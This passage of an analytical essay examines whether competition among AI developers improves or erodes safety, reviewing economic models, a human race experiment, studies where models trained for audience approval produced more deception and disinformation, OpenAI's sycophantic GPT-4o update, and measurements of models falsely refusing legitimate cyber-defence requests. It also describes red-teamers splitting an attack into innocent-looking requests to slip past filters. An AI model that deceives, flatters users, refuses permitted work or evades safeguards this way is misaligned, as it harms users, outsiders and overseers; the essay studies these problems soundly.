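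Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and models smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training. The model also assumes that more safety investment never makes a system less useful. Tsoy reasons that companies have already chosen the balance between caution and usefulness that minimises their costs, and that extra training data only bring the system closer to it. That assumption makes sense for a chatbot that gives wrong booking terms, but it leaves out the choice a developer faces with dual-use requests, where the balance itself is in dispute and stricter settings turn away more engineers.

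Harm that clients do not pay for could also reverse the finding about them. In the six-client example, the clients' safety training is about 9% above the level that maximizes the sum of profits and consumers' gains from their purchases. That sum omits injuries to consumers, which Tsoy adds in an appendix. Under the appendix's equations, the excess becomes a shortfall once the preventable harm that clients do not pay for exceeds about 22% of the preventable accident costs that they do pay. Harm to outsiders would have the same effect, and with misuse, the unpaid harm could be far larger relative to the costs clients pay.

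Making the provider liable does not always increase investment in safety. If a regulator only divides the existing liability differently, the provider raises its fees to cover its share, and investment stays the same. Additional liability encourages more investment when training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly reduces profits, which lowers the return on investing in safety.

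### Rules that make a product less safe

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model for a particular use. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, so customers pay for every improvement. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows what happens if the companies split revenue equally and a regulator sets a minimum level of safety.

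| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule in the middle row requires slightly less safety than the market already supplied, yet safety falls. Without the rule, if the developer cuts its safety work, the product becomes less safe and the developer earns less. The rule lets the developer do no safety work and leave the specialist to bring the product up to the legal minimum. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind reduces safety.

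Rules that bind both companies work much better in this example. They get the companies out of a prisoner's dilemma, and both earn more than they would without regulation.

Tsoy finds that weak safety rules do not backfire, and attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' model to that model's cost assumptions and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. There, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done. In Tsoy's model, clients already make up for a provider's cuts to safety, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to leave the work to them. Regulators could therefore check whether specialist companies already repair the less safe models that developers supply. If they do, a weak rule is less likely to do damage.

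### New companies with less to lose

A developer may also value safety because it fears a scandal, especially if it is large and well known. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and an entrant that wants to overtake it. Each decides how many of its training examples to label with the most useful answer and how many with the safest. The public and regulators watch the established company more closely, so it must meet a stricter safety standard to protect its reputation.

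Usefulness and safety partly conflict, so the stricter standard lowers the established company's performance, even with unlimited data. The entrant only has to beat this reduced performance, which it can do with a finite amount of data.

With parameters based on language models, when the established company has little data, the amount the entrant needs grows in proportion to it. Beyond a certain point, a sixteenfold increase in the established company's data raises the entrant's requirement only about eightfold, and eventually further increases don't raise it at all. The entrant's advantage shrinks quickly as its safety standard approaches the established company's. When the established company has unlimited data, halving the gap between their safety standards multiplies the data the entrant needs by about eight or more.

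This supports the premise that a less restrictive rival can take customers away. Concern for reputation makes the large company safer, but some of its customers then move to a less safe company. The result depends on a conflict between safety and performance, which Tsoy's model rules out. The more closely the safe answer matches the useful one, the more data an entrant needs.

### Choosing among systems with different faults

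Buyers who want good advice may find that every system on sale favours its maker. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who consults several AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model favours effective treatments, other things being equal, but also favours its sponsor's drugs, so no single model shares the doctor's goals.

Competition can still serve her well if a weighted combination of the models' goals comes close to her own. Write *u* for the value that she places on an outcome and *Uᵢ* for the value to company *i*. The condition is that some non-negative weights *wᵢ* and a constant *c* make

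*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c*

almost equal to *u* for every action she might take and every state of the world. In geometric terms, her utility lies near the convex hull of theirs, the set of all their weighted averages. In the drug example, one company's extra sale is another's lost sale. If every relevant company takes part, the biases cancel in a simple average and leave the doctor's own aim.

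Suppose the companies are withholding evidence that would lead the doctor to prescribe better. Better prescriptions would raise her utility and therefore the weighted combination of the companies' utilities, so at least one company would gain. If that company's model can supply the evidence, the company has a reason to have it do so, which means that withholding the evidence was not a Nash equilibrium.

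Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. In the first, if a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to her best action, she also finds that action in every equilibrium among the competing models. In the second, a user who reports her beliefs honestly and chooses with some random error does nearly as well as she would with an aligned model, provided that such a model could teach her roughly how good each option is. In the third, the user tests all the models and then uses only the best one, and the guarantee requires no further assumptions about what each party knows.

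They also tested whether the condition is realistic. A language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which represented the user's values. It then judged them under up to 100 rephrased prompts, which represented imperfect attempts to copy those values. A weighted mixture of the copies came closer to the original than the best single copy did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls.

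Averaging helps with random mistakes and rival sponsors because their biases point in different directions. But if every company profits when a doctor prescribes something rather than nothing, averaging will not remove the bias toward prescribing. AI developers likewise share an interest in having customers use their products more.

The guarantee also covers only what the user wants. If some combination of developers' interests matched the extortionist's, competition would serve him well too. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the result is about direct alignment, but protecting the hospital's patients requires social alignment.

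### The claim that competition has improved alignment

In an American Enterprise Institute article, *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the market has already pushed developers in the right direction. He grants that the rush to release models creates pressure to skimp on testing, but says it has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools.

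His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, sabotage, flattery or willingness to help with misuse. A separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says that such auditors gave his team its first alignment metric "to hill-climb on", meaning one it could improve step by step. Measured misalignment fell substantially over 2025, even as models became more capable. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, but calls xAI "a different story altogether".

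xAI, the exception, weakens Rinehart's explanation because it sells in the same market, so competition alone cannot have been enough to produce the improvement. Rinehart also has no comparison with a less competitive industry, where better techniques might have produced the same trend. Companies that train their models for a test may raise the score more than they improve behaviour elsewhere. Rinehart warns that the trend is not guaranteed to continue as capabilities grow.

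Some safety work also makes a product better. People sometimes call this an alignment windfall, the opposite of an alignment tax. Training a language model on human ratings makes it more useful and less likely to suggest violence. Tools that reveal how a model reached an answer can help engineers find ordinary bugs and signs of deception. An AI research assistant that divides a literature review into steps appeals more to scientists because they can check its work, and the steps also make it easier to supervise.

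Whether such examples answer the worry about competition depends on what "safety" includes. Buyers want a coding system that does not delete their files or falsify test results. They see this as part of good performance, so developers who compete on performance have good reason to supply it. The worry concerns safety that does not help the product win customers, which developers under pressure can cut without losing sales.

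Petri's categories include both harms to the customer, such as deception and sabotage, and harms to others, such as help with misuse. An overall score can improve because models lie less to their users, even if they help extortionists just as often. Rinehart reports only the overall trend, so his evidence cannot show how help with misuse changed.

In Tsoy's model, nearly all safety counts as performance because accidents cost the clients money, which explains much of why its conclusions are optimistic. The division can also change. For example, a large fine for helping an extortionist would make some of the harm to his victims a cost for the developer.

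### Ford's seat belts

Buyers do not always pay for safety that benefits them directly. Car manufacturers often cited seat belts as proof that "safety doesn't sell". Nash Motors put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them. In September 1955 Ford made safety a central theme in advertising its 1956 cars. Stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel were standard, and seat belts and interior padding were optional.

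*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history prepared for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford found one in seven new-car buyers (about 14%) ordered seat belts, far more than it had expected. A commonly quoted figure is much lower, with only 2% of Ford buyers taking the $27 option.

The $27 bought a padded instrument panel, padded sun visors and two front belts, according to a price list in *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*. The padding alone cost $18, so the belts added $9, which matches the price in The Henry Ford's museum catalogue entry, *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design, 1956*. Ronan also mentions a cost of about $30 for two belts with installation. The 2% might count only people who bought the full package, but that is a guess. Ronan's figure is the better guide to demand for belts, because it comes from a detailed history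 of Ford's experience.

The campaign's effect on car sales is harder to judge. Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* repeats the usual verdict that promoting safety did not increase sales. Ronan points out that 1956 was a bad year for the whole industry. Ford's factory car sales fell by 25.5%, compared with 26.6% for the industry, and its share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars. These figures give little support to the claim that promoting safety drove customers away, but they do not prove that it helped, since Ford changed its advertising partway through the year.

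Ford ordered the change in January 1956, after Chevrolet had pulled ahead, and returned to advertising style and power. Ronan also reports critics' claims that General Motors executives had pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes might put people off driving. By then, Ford's attempt to compete on safety had already improved what General Motors sold. General Motors' engineers had disparaged seat belts and the company had planned not to offer them, but it was offering them by late autumn 1955.

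Six out of seven buyers still went without belts. Some mistakenly believed, for example, that they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car. Others disliked the inconvenience or feared that belts would stain their clothes. Ford also did not price the optional equipment to make a profit. Ronan says Ford supplied it at cost, and *Ford Pioneers Auto Safety* says Ford sold it below cost.

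Car buyers who did want protection could not easily tell whether a seat belt would provide it. In early 1956 Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belt and found that two thirds failed minimum standards, with buckles breaking and stitching tearing. The failures included belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard offered as optional equipment. Buyers could not have discovered this in a showroom, so a manufacturer that spent more on a stronger belt had little way to prove it was stronger.

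Seat belts are an easier test for the market than misuse would be, because a belt protects the person who pays for it. Companies that buy AI systems may be better informed than motorists were in 1956, and they can run their own tests. But even with better information, they have no direct financial reason to pay for preventing an attack on somebody else.

### Which harms a market can price

A market can price a harm when the buyer suffers it, can recognise it in time to choose another product, and can trace it to the system that caused it. Frequent small errors usually meet these conditions. For example, a travel agency can count complaints about its chatbot, estimate what they cost and offer the developer more for a system that causes fewer. Hidden defects that hurt the buyer are harder to price, but independent testing can help, as it did with seat belts.

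| Harm | Who bears it | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking terms from a client's chatbot | The client and its customers | Rewards fewer errors |
| False refusal of an engineer's request | The paying user | Rewards fewer refusals |
| A defect that buyers cannot see | The buyer | Rewards safety if someone publishes reliable tests |
| An extortionist's attack on a hospital | Outsiders | Gives little reward for prevention unless the developer faces liability or bad publicity |
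| A disaster that also ruins the developers | Nearly everyone | Gives too little reward for caution, because each developer counts only its own losses |

For dual-use requests, market pressure therefore reflects the harm from false refusals much more accurately than the harm from misuse. The engineer knows at once that the system has refused her, but a hospital that suffers an attack may never learn which system the extortionist used, and may not be a customer who could switch to another developer.

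## Experiments with competing people and competing models

Researchers can test economic models' assumptions about how people respond to competition by putting people, or AI models, into a contest and recording what they do.

### A race between pairs of people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs.

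In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 units and the rival earned 0.6, while two Unsafe players earned 2 each and two Safe players earned 1 each. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

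A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that. The same rule applied to tied players, but losers faced no risk of a setback.

The table shows what players could expect to earn if they never changed their move.

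| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, each player does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the rival's choice, as in the middle range of the earlier worked game.

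Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, and they could gain by choosing Unsafe occasionally even when choosing it every round would be ruinous. For example, if the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins the whole prize instead of half, with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units.

### What the participants did

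The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They had expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but in both groups the average participant chose Unsafe in about 56% of rounds after the first. They had also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. People in that group chose Unsafe about 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions, which adjust for age, sex, nationality and the history of the race. In the 10% group, 69% of people came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

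The participants also chose Unsafe more often than the theory implied. The researchers compared four simple strategies and found that at 90% the only stable one is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Two players who both do this never choose Unsafe.

The more interesting results are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. Such results need repeating with new participants, because anyone who searches through enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

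The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. In the main regressions, the odds were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the other variables included. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, the ratio is only about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). That regression accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so the larger ratios may partly reflect those differences rather than reactions to the rival.

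The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the simplest regressions that include race position, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. In a more detailed regression, where the effect of position can depend on both players' previous moves, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe after both had chosen Safe. This result is statistically significant when the regression includes each player's first move (*p* = 0.048) but not when it leaves that out (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to the opposite pattern, with those ahead somewhat more likely to choose it again.

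The rules also suggest a reason other than fear for reckless play by people who were behind. Losers faced no setback, so a player too far behind to win could choose Unsafe and earn 1.4 units more per round without risk.

In this game, only the player who takes a risk can suffer a setback from it, so the experiment does not test whether competitors are willing to harm outsiders, which is the central worry about misuse. People might be either more or less careful with a stranger's money than with their own.

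### Models trained to win an audience

In a second experiment, the competitors are AI models, and both customers and outsiders can be harmed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win approval in sales, elections and social media. They presented the work at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. They use the term "Moloch's Bargain" for competitive success that makes models less aligned.

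The training worked as follows.

1. The model read a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. It then wrote two sales pitches, campaign statements or posts, under instructions to stay faithful to the source.
2. Twenty simulated people read both versions, commented on them and picked one. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, played all twenty.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the version that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
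4. The trained model then competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles.

A larger model, GPT-4o, graded the texts for five kinds of objectionable content. In one example, the description of a watch case did not mention its material, and neither did the untrained model's pitch. After the basic training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone.

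The table gives the results of training with text feedback. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of the time.

| Market | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contests that the trained model won | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales | Misrepresentation, before and after | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Contests that the trained model won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections | Populist language, before and after | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
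| Elections | Disinformation, before and after | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Contests that the trained model won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media | Disinformation, before and after | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouragement of unsafe acts, before and after | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten pairs of figures got worse. In the tenth, Llama won more contests on social media while its disinformation fell by a substantial 29%.

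El and Zou's summary reports relative changes, which can make small differences look large. It lists a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is the rise in the share of Llama's pitches that were deceptive, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. GPT-4o graded the untrained model's pitches three times and flagged between 1.8% and 2.5% of them, so the change is no bigger than the variation between gradings. The 189% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much better supported, because the three gradings ranged from 1.6% to 1.8% before training and from 4.7% to 4.9% after it.

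The two figures in the sales pair also come from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the run with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. The election figures combine Llama's gain with Qwen's increases in harmful content. Using Llama for both makes the rise in disinformation larger (26.2% instead of 22.3%) and the rise in populism smaller (8.5% instead of 12.5%), so the mixing doesn't consistently exaggerate the effect.

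### Did deception win the contests?

The sales results do not support the suggestion, in the word "bargain", that the models became more persuasive by becoming less honest. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama model's pitches. Even if each of those pitches had turned an even chance into a certain win, together they would account for 1.3 of the 5.9 points that the model gained. Nearly all the rest must have come from honest pitches, unless GPT-4o missed many dishonest ones. A shop could probably have thrown out the flagged pitches and kept most of the extra sales.

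Qwen's sales results support the same conclusion. In the basic form of training, its misrepresentation rose by more than half while its share of wins barely changed. Fine-tuning itself may have made the model less faithful to its source material, and a comparison with the untrained model cannot separate that from the effect of pleasing an audience.

### The graders and the audience

The automatic grader used fairly crude tests. For "disinformation", it checked whether a text contained quantitative claims that were missing from the source. This test catches a post that gives 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78. It would miss a false accusation without numbers, and it would flag a correct figure that came from outside the source. For "populism", the grader looked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which real candidates routinely use.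 El and Zou count these phrases as misalignment because, they argue, such language oversimplifies issues and deepens divisions, but a statement can be populist without being false.

The grader agreed well with human judgement on 100 texts, 20 for each kind of content, except on encouragement of unsafe acts, where it missed four of ten cases. But only ten texts of each kind were innocent, which is probably too few to reveal a false alarm rate of two in every hundred. False alarms at that rate could account for nearly all the misrepresentation the grader found in Llama's original pitches. They would affect the trained and untrained models alike, so they would not create an increase by themselves unless training also changed the writing style in a way that made the grader flag more innocent texts.

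The increase in some kinds of harmful content depends on the simulated audience. El and Zou first used characters from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, then repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models again won more contests. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%.

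El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on real people. They showed pairs of sales pitches for 49 products to 38 participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is very close to the simulated result. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. It is still good evidence that the simulation predicted what people find persuasive in a sales pitch.

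The experiment is weaker evidence about whether honesty loses sales in practice. The participants chose between two descriptions, without buying anything or finding out later that the watch case was not silicone. Real customers return goods and write reviews. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the problem. Voters and social media users have fewer ways to penalise such claims, since a vote cannot be withdrawn after an election.

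Other experiments give mixed results. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models trained to get the best deal for themselves also became more deceptive, although the training didn't reward deception. Their language stayed bland, but their offers went beyond the price at which the other side should have walked away. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in deception after fifty steps of training on live rewards, whether the rewards favoured business results or honesty. Fifty steps may have been too few.

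Together, the experiments support a modest version of El and Zou's claim, that training a model to win approval can increase dishonest content even when its instructions call for honesty. They do not support the stronger claim that competitive training "consistently erodes alignment".

### An update that users liked

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with hundreds of millions of real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

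OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, so nobody can tell from the episode how much of the problem came from the user ratings alone.

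Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good. An A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

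The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the impressions of a few experts. It went with the numbers because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

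The New York Times later gave a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, and the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI's own explanation mentions that users liked the model. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI says its A/B tests generally measure usage patterns, among other things. But return visits matter more directly to a company trying to grow than whether users like the model.

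### How approval and service come apart

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has quarrelled with his sister and plans never to speak to her again. The chatbot could give a candid answer, asking how the quarrel might look from her side, or an agreeable one, praising him for standing up for himself. In an invented example, 60 of 100 men who get the candid answer give it a thumbs-up, compared with 75 of 100 who get the agreeable one. Training on those ratings makes agreeable answers more common. If 40 of the men who got the agreeable answer regret the break with their sister six months later, compared with 10 of the others, the ratings won't reflect it because the men gave them earlier.

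An A/B test that counts thumbs, preferences and visits over a few days also measures whether users enjoyed the answers, so a model can pass it with the fault that training introduced. The expert testers' impressions mattered because the testers judged the answers by a different standard.

Experiments suggest that the example is realistic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The paper also describes two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one of them, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Talking to it also made them less inclined to act for the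 good of others.

This is harder for the market to correct than the errors of the travel agency's chatbot, which customers complain about. The man with the sister does not complain, because he thinks he got good advice, and if he compared two chatbots he might well choose the one that served him worse. Some of the harm also falls on his sister, who was never a customer.

Some cases may be much more serious than a family quarrel. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling e-mails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and The Decoder adds that nine were hospitalized and three died. The e-mails began a month before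 the April update, so the update cannot explain the whole problem. The cases also don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

### From the experiments to real developers

The argument about competition needs a comparison between more and less competitive conditions, and none of the three designs includes one. Every participant in Fernández Domingos and Han's race had one rival and the same prize, so nobody can compare their choices with those of people working alone. El and Zou did not vary the number of competitors or the reward for winning. OpenAI's explanations do not mention rivals, and a monopolist that wanted people to use its chatbot more often could have made the same mistake. Competition gives a developer more reason to seek approval, but these studies don't measure how much more.

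The race experiment's most useful evidence is about how people react to each other. If the result about copying a rival holds up, a developer that sees another company cut corners is likely to follow, and visible restraint might spread in the same way. This would fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms hold back only while they can observe each other. But the extra payment for an Unsafe move was worth less than three pence, and participants decided alone within two minutes. A company has executives, lawyers and investors, who may restrain one another or add to the pressure.

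El and Zou's results apply most directly to businesses that adapt a developer's model to sell things or attract attention, and the developer has to decide whether to allow this. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's system rejected the job with election material as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media jobs. Restricting those jobs too would turn away paying customers whose purposes are mostly ordinary, a problem similar to that of the hospital engineer and the extortionist.

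OpenAI's update is the only one of the three cases in which a real developer decided whether to release a model. It is a single case, told largely by the company involved, but it shows how competitive pressure can affect decisions inside a developer. Nobody had to decide that users' welfare mattered less than growth. The company had numbers showing the update's benefits but only a feeling that something was wrong, and it had no rule that gave the feeling enough weight. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

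The episode is weaker evidence about misuse, because the damage came from ordinary conversations with people who meant no harm. At the time, the safety tests that could stop a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, and they did not stop this one. A developer might guard carefully against malicious users and still release a model that flatters everyone else.

A closer experiment would train a model on the approval of security engineers who ask dual-use questions, then measure how much more it helps an extortionist.

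## Measurements of how well systems tell harmful requests from legitimate ones

The argument about competition depends on developers being unable to tell the hospital engineer from the extortionist, so it matters how often their systems confuse the two and whether better technology is making such mistakes rarer.

### Why text is weak evidence of purpose

Anyone can type a claim about themselves at no cost. The engineer can write that she has permission to test the server, and so can the extortionist. Evidence changes the odds that a sender means harm by the ratio

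P(evidence | harmful sender) / P(evidence | legitimate sender).

If four in ten extortionists and four in ten legitimate users claim to have permission, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the developer learns nothing from the claim. If extortionists make the claim more often because they have more need of an excuse, it is weak evidence against the sender. An admission of bad purpose is much stronger evidence because few legitimate users would write one, but it identifies only careless criminals.

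Models still respond strongly to stated purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests for identical actions in a company's cloud storage that differ only in their introductions. Three frontier models refused the request whose introduction stated a malicious purpose and complied with the other.

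Professionals and criminals also use much of the same vocabulary. A defender who finds malware on a server has to ask how it works, in much the same words as someone who wants to write it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes harmful cyber prompts as "very similar to common and valuable defensive cybersecurity requests" and somewhat similar to ordinary coding requests, which are even more common.

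A harmful project can also consist of parts that look innocent on their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model the company released in September with extra filters, describes a test in which outside specialists spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce known attacks. They reported 11 possible safeguard failures. In ten of these, they had split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. They never got a complete working attack from the model alone, but the result shows how a filter can classify every request correctly and still miss the harmful project. Examining a user's whole history helps only up to a point, because legitimate projects consist of similar parts.

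### The arithmetic of a rare offence

When few requests are malicious, even an accurate filter flags mostly legitimate ones. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 dual-use requests are malicious and that a developer can choose between two filters.

| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught | 95 of 100 (95%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | 19,998 of 999,900 (2%) | about 2,000 of 999,900 (0.2%) |
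| Share of flagged requests that are malicious | 0.47% | 3.4% |

The strict filter allows about 98% of legitimate requests and flags 95% of malicious ones, yet more than 99.5% of the requests it flags come from legitimate users. The looser filter lets through 25 more malicious requests but wrongly refuses about 18,000 fewer legitimate users. The strict filter is therefore the better choice only if stopping one misuse matters more than avoiding about 720 false refusals.

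A developer and the rest of society would often disagree about which filter is better. Suppose an answer is worth $100 to a legitimate user and a successful misuse does $200,000 of harm. The strict filter prevents an extra $5 million of harm and loses about $1.8 million of benefit, so society should prefer it. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that the developer collects a tenth of the benefit and bears a fiftieth of the harm. The strict filter then costs the developer about $180,000 in revenue and saves it $100,000, so it chooses the looser one. It would choose the strict filter only if one misuse did more harm to society than about 3,600 false refusals.

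The break-even figure of 720 depends heavily on how rare malicious requests are. If 1,000 of the million requests are malicious, it falls to about 72. Rivals' systems also affect the figure. If half the people the filter stops get the same help from another company's system, stopping a request is worth half as much, and the figure doubles from 720 to 1,440.

Each of these filters does better on one kind of error and worse on the other, so switching between them only exchanges one kind of error for the other. A filter that caught 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flagged 0.2% of legitimate ones would shrink the trade-off. Every developer should prefer that filter to the other two, regardless of how much the developer cares about the victims.

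### Refusals at a cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured false refusals among legitimate cyber defenders. Most of the team work at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. They collected 2,390 exchanges, each a single prompt and answer, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The students all had permission, so every refusal was a mistake.

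The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), 6.6%. The models most often refused requests for system hardening (closing weaknesses in a system's settings), rejecting 43.8% of them. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities, but no requests to read logs.

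Prompts containing any of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other prompts. The paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but they contain different prompts, and students who wrote "exploit" may have been asking for riskier things.

The words also explain only a small part of the problem. The published percentages imply that about 118 prompts contained one of them, so roughly seven in eight refusals came from prompts with none. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict refusals. Given one refused and one answered prompt, a program that used numerical representations of their meaning picked out the refused one about 83% of the time. A program given only whether each prompt contained attack-related words or a claim of permission did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.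 The models seem to react to requests close in meaning to an attack, and a defender cannot avoid making such requests by choosing different words.

Models were more likely to refuse requests that claimed permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed such claims, the 21.8% rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that people who are trying to trick them often claim permission, or they may treat the claim as a sign that the task is sensitive.

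This result is based on about 130 prompts, and the fall was roughly 11 refusals. The rewriting sometimes changed more than the claim of permission, and a model may answer a request the second time after refusing it the first. The highest rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both an attack-related word and a claim of permission, is based on about ten prompts.

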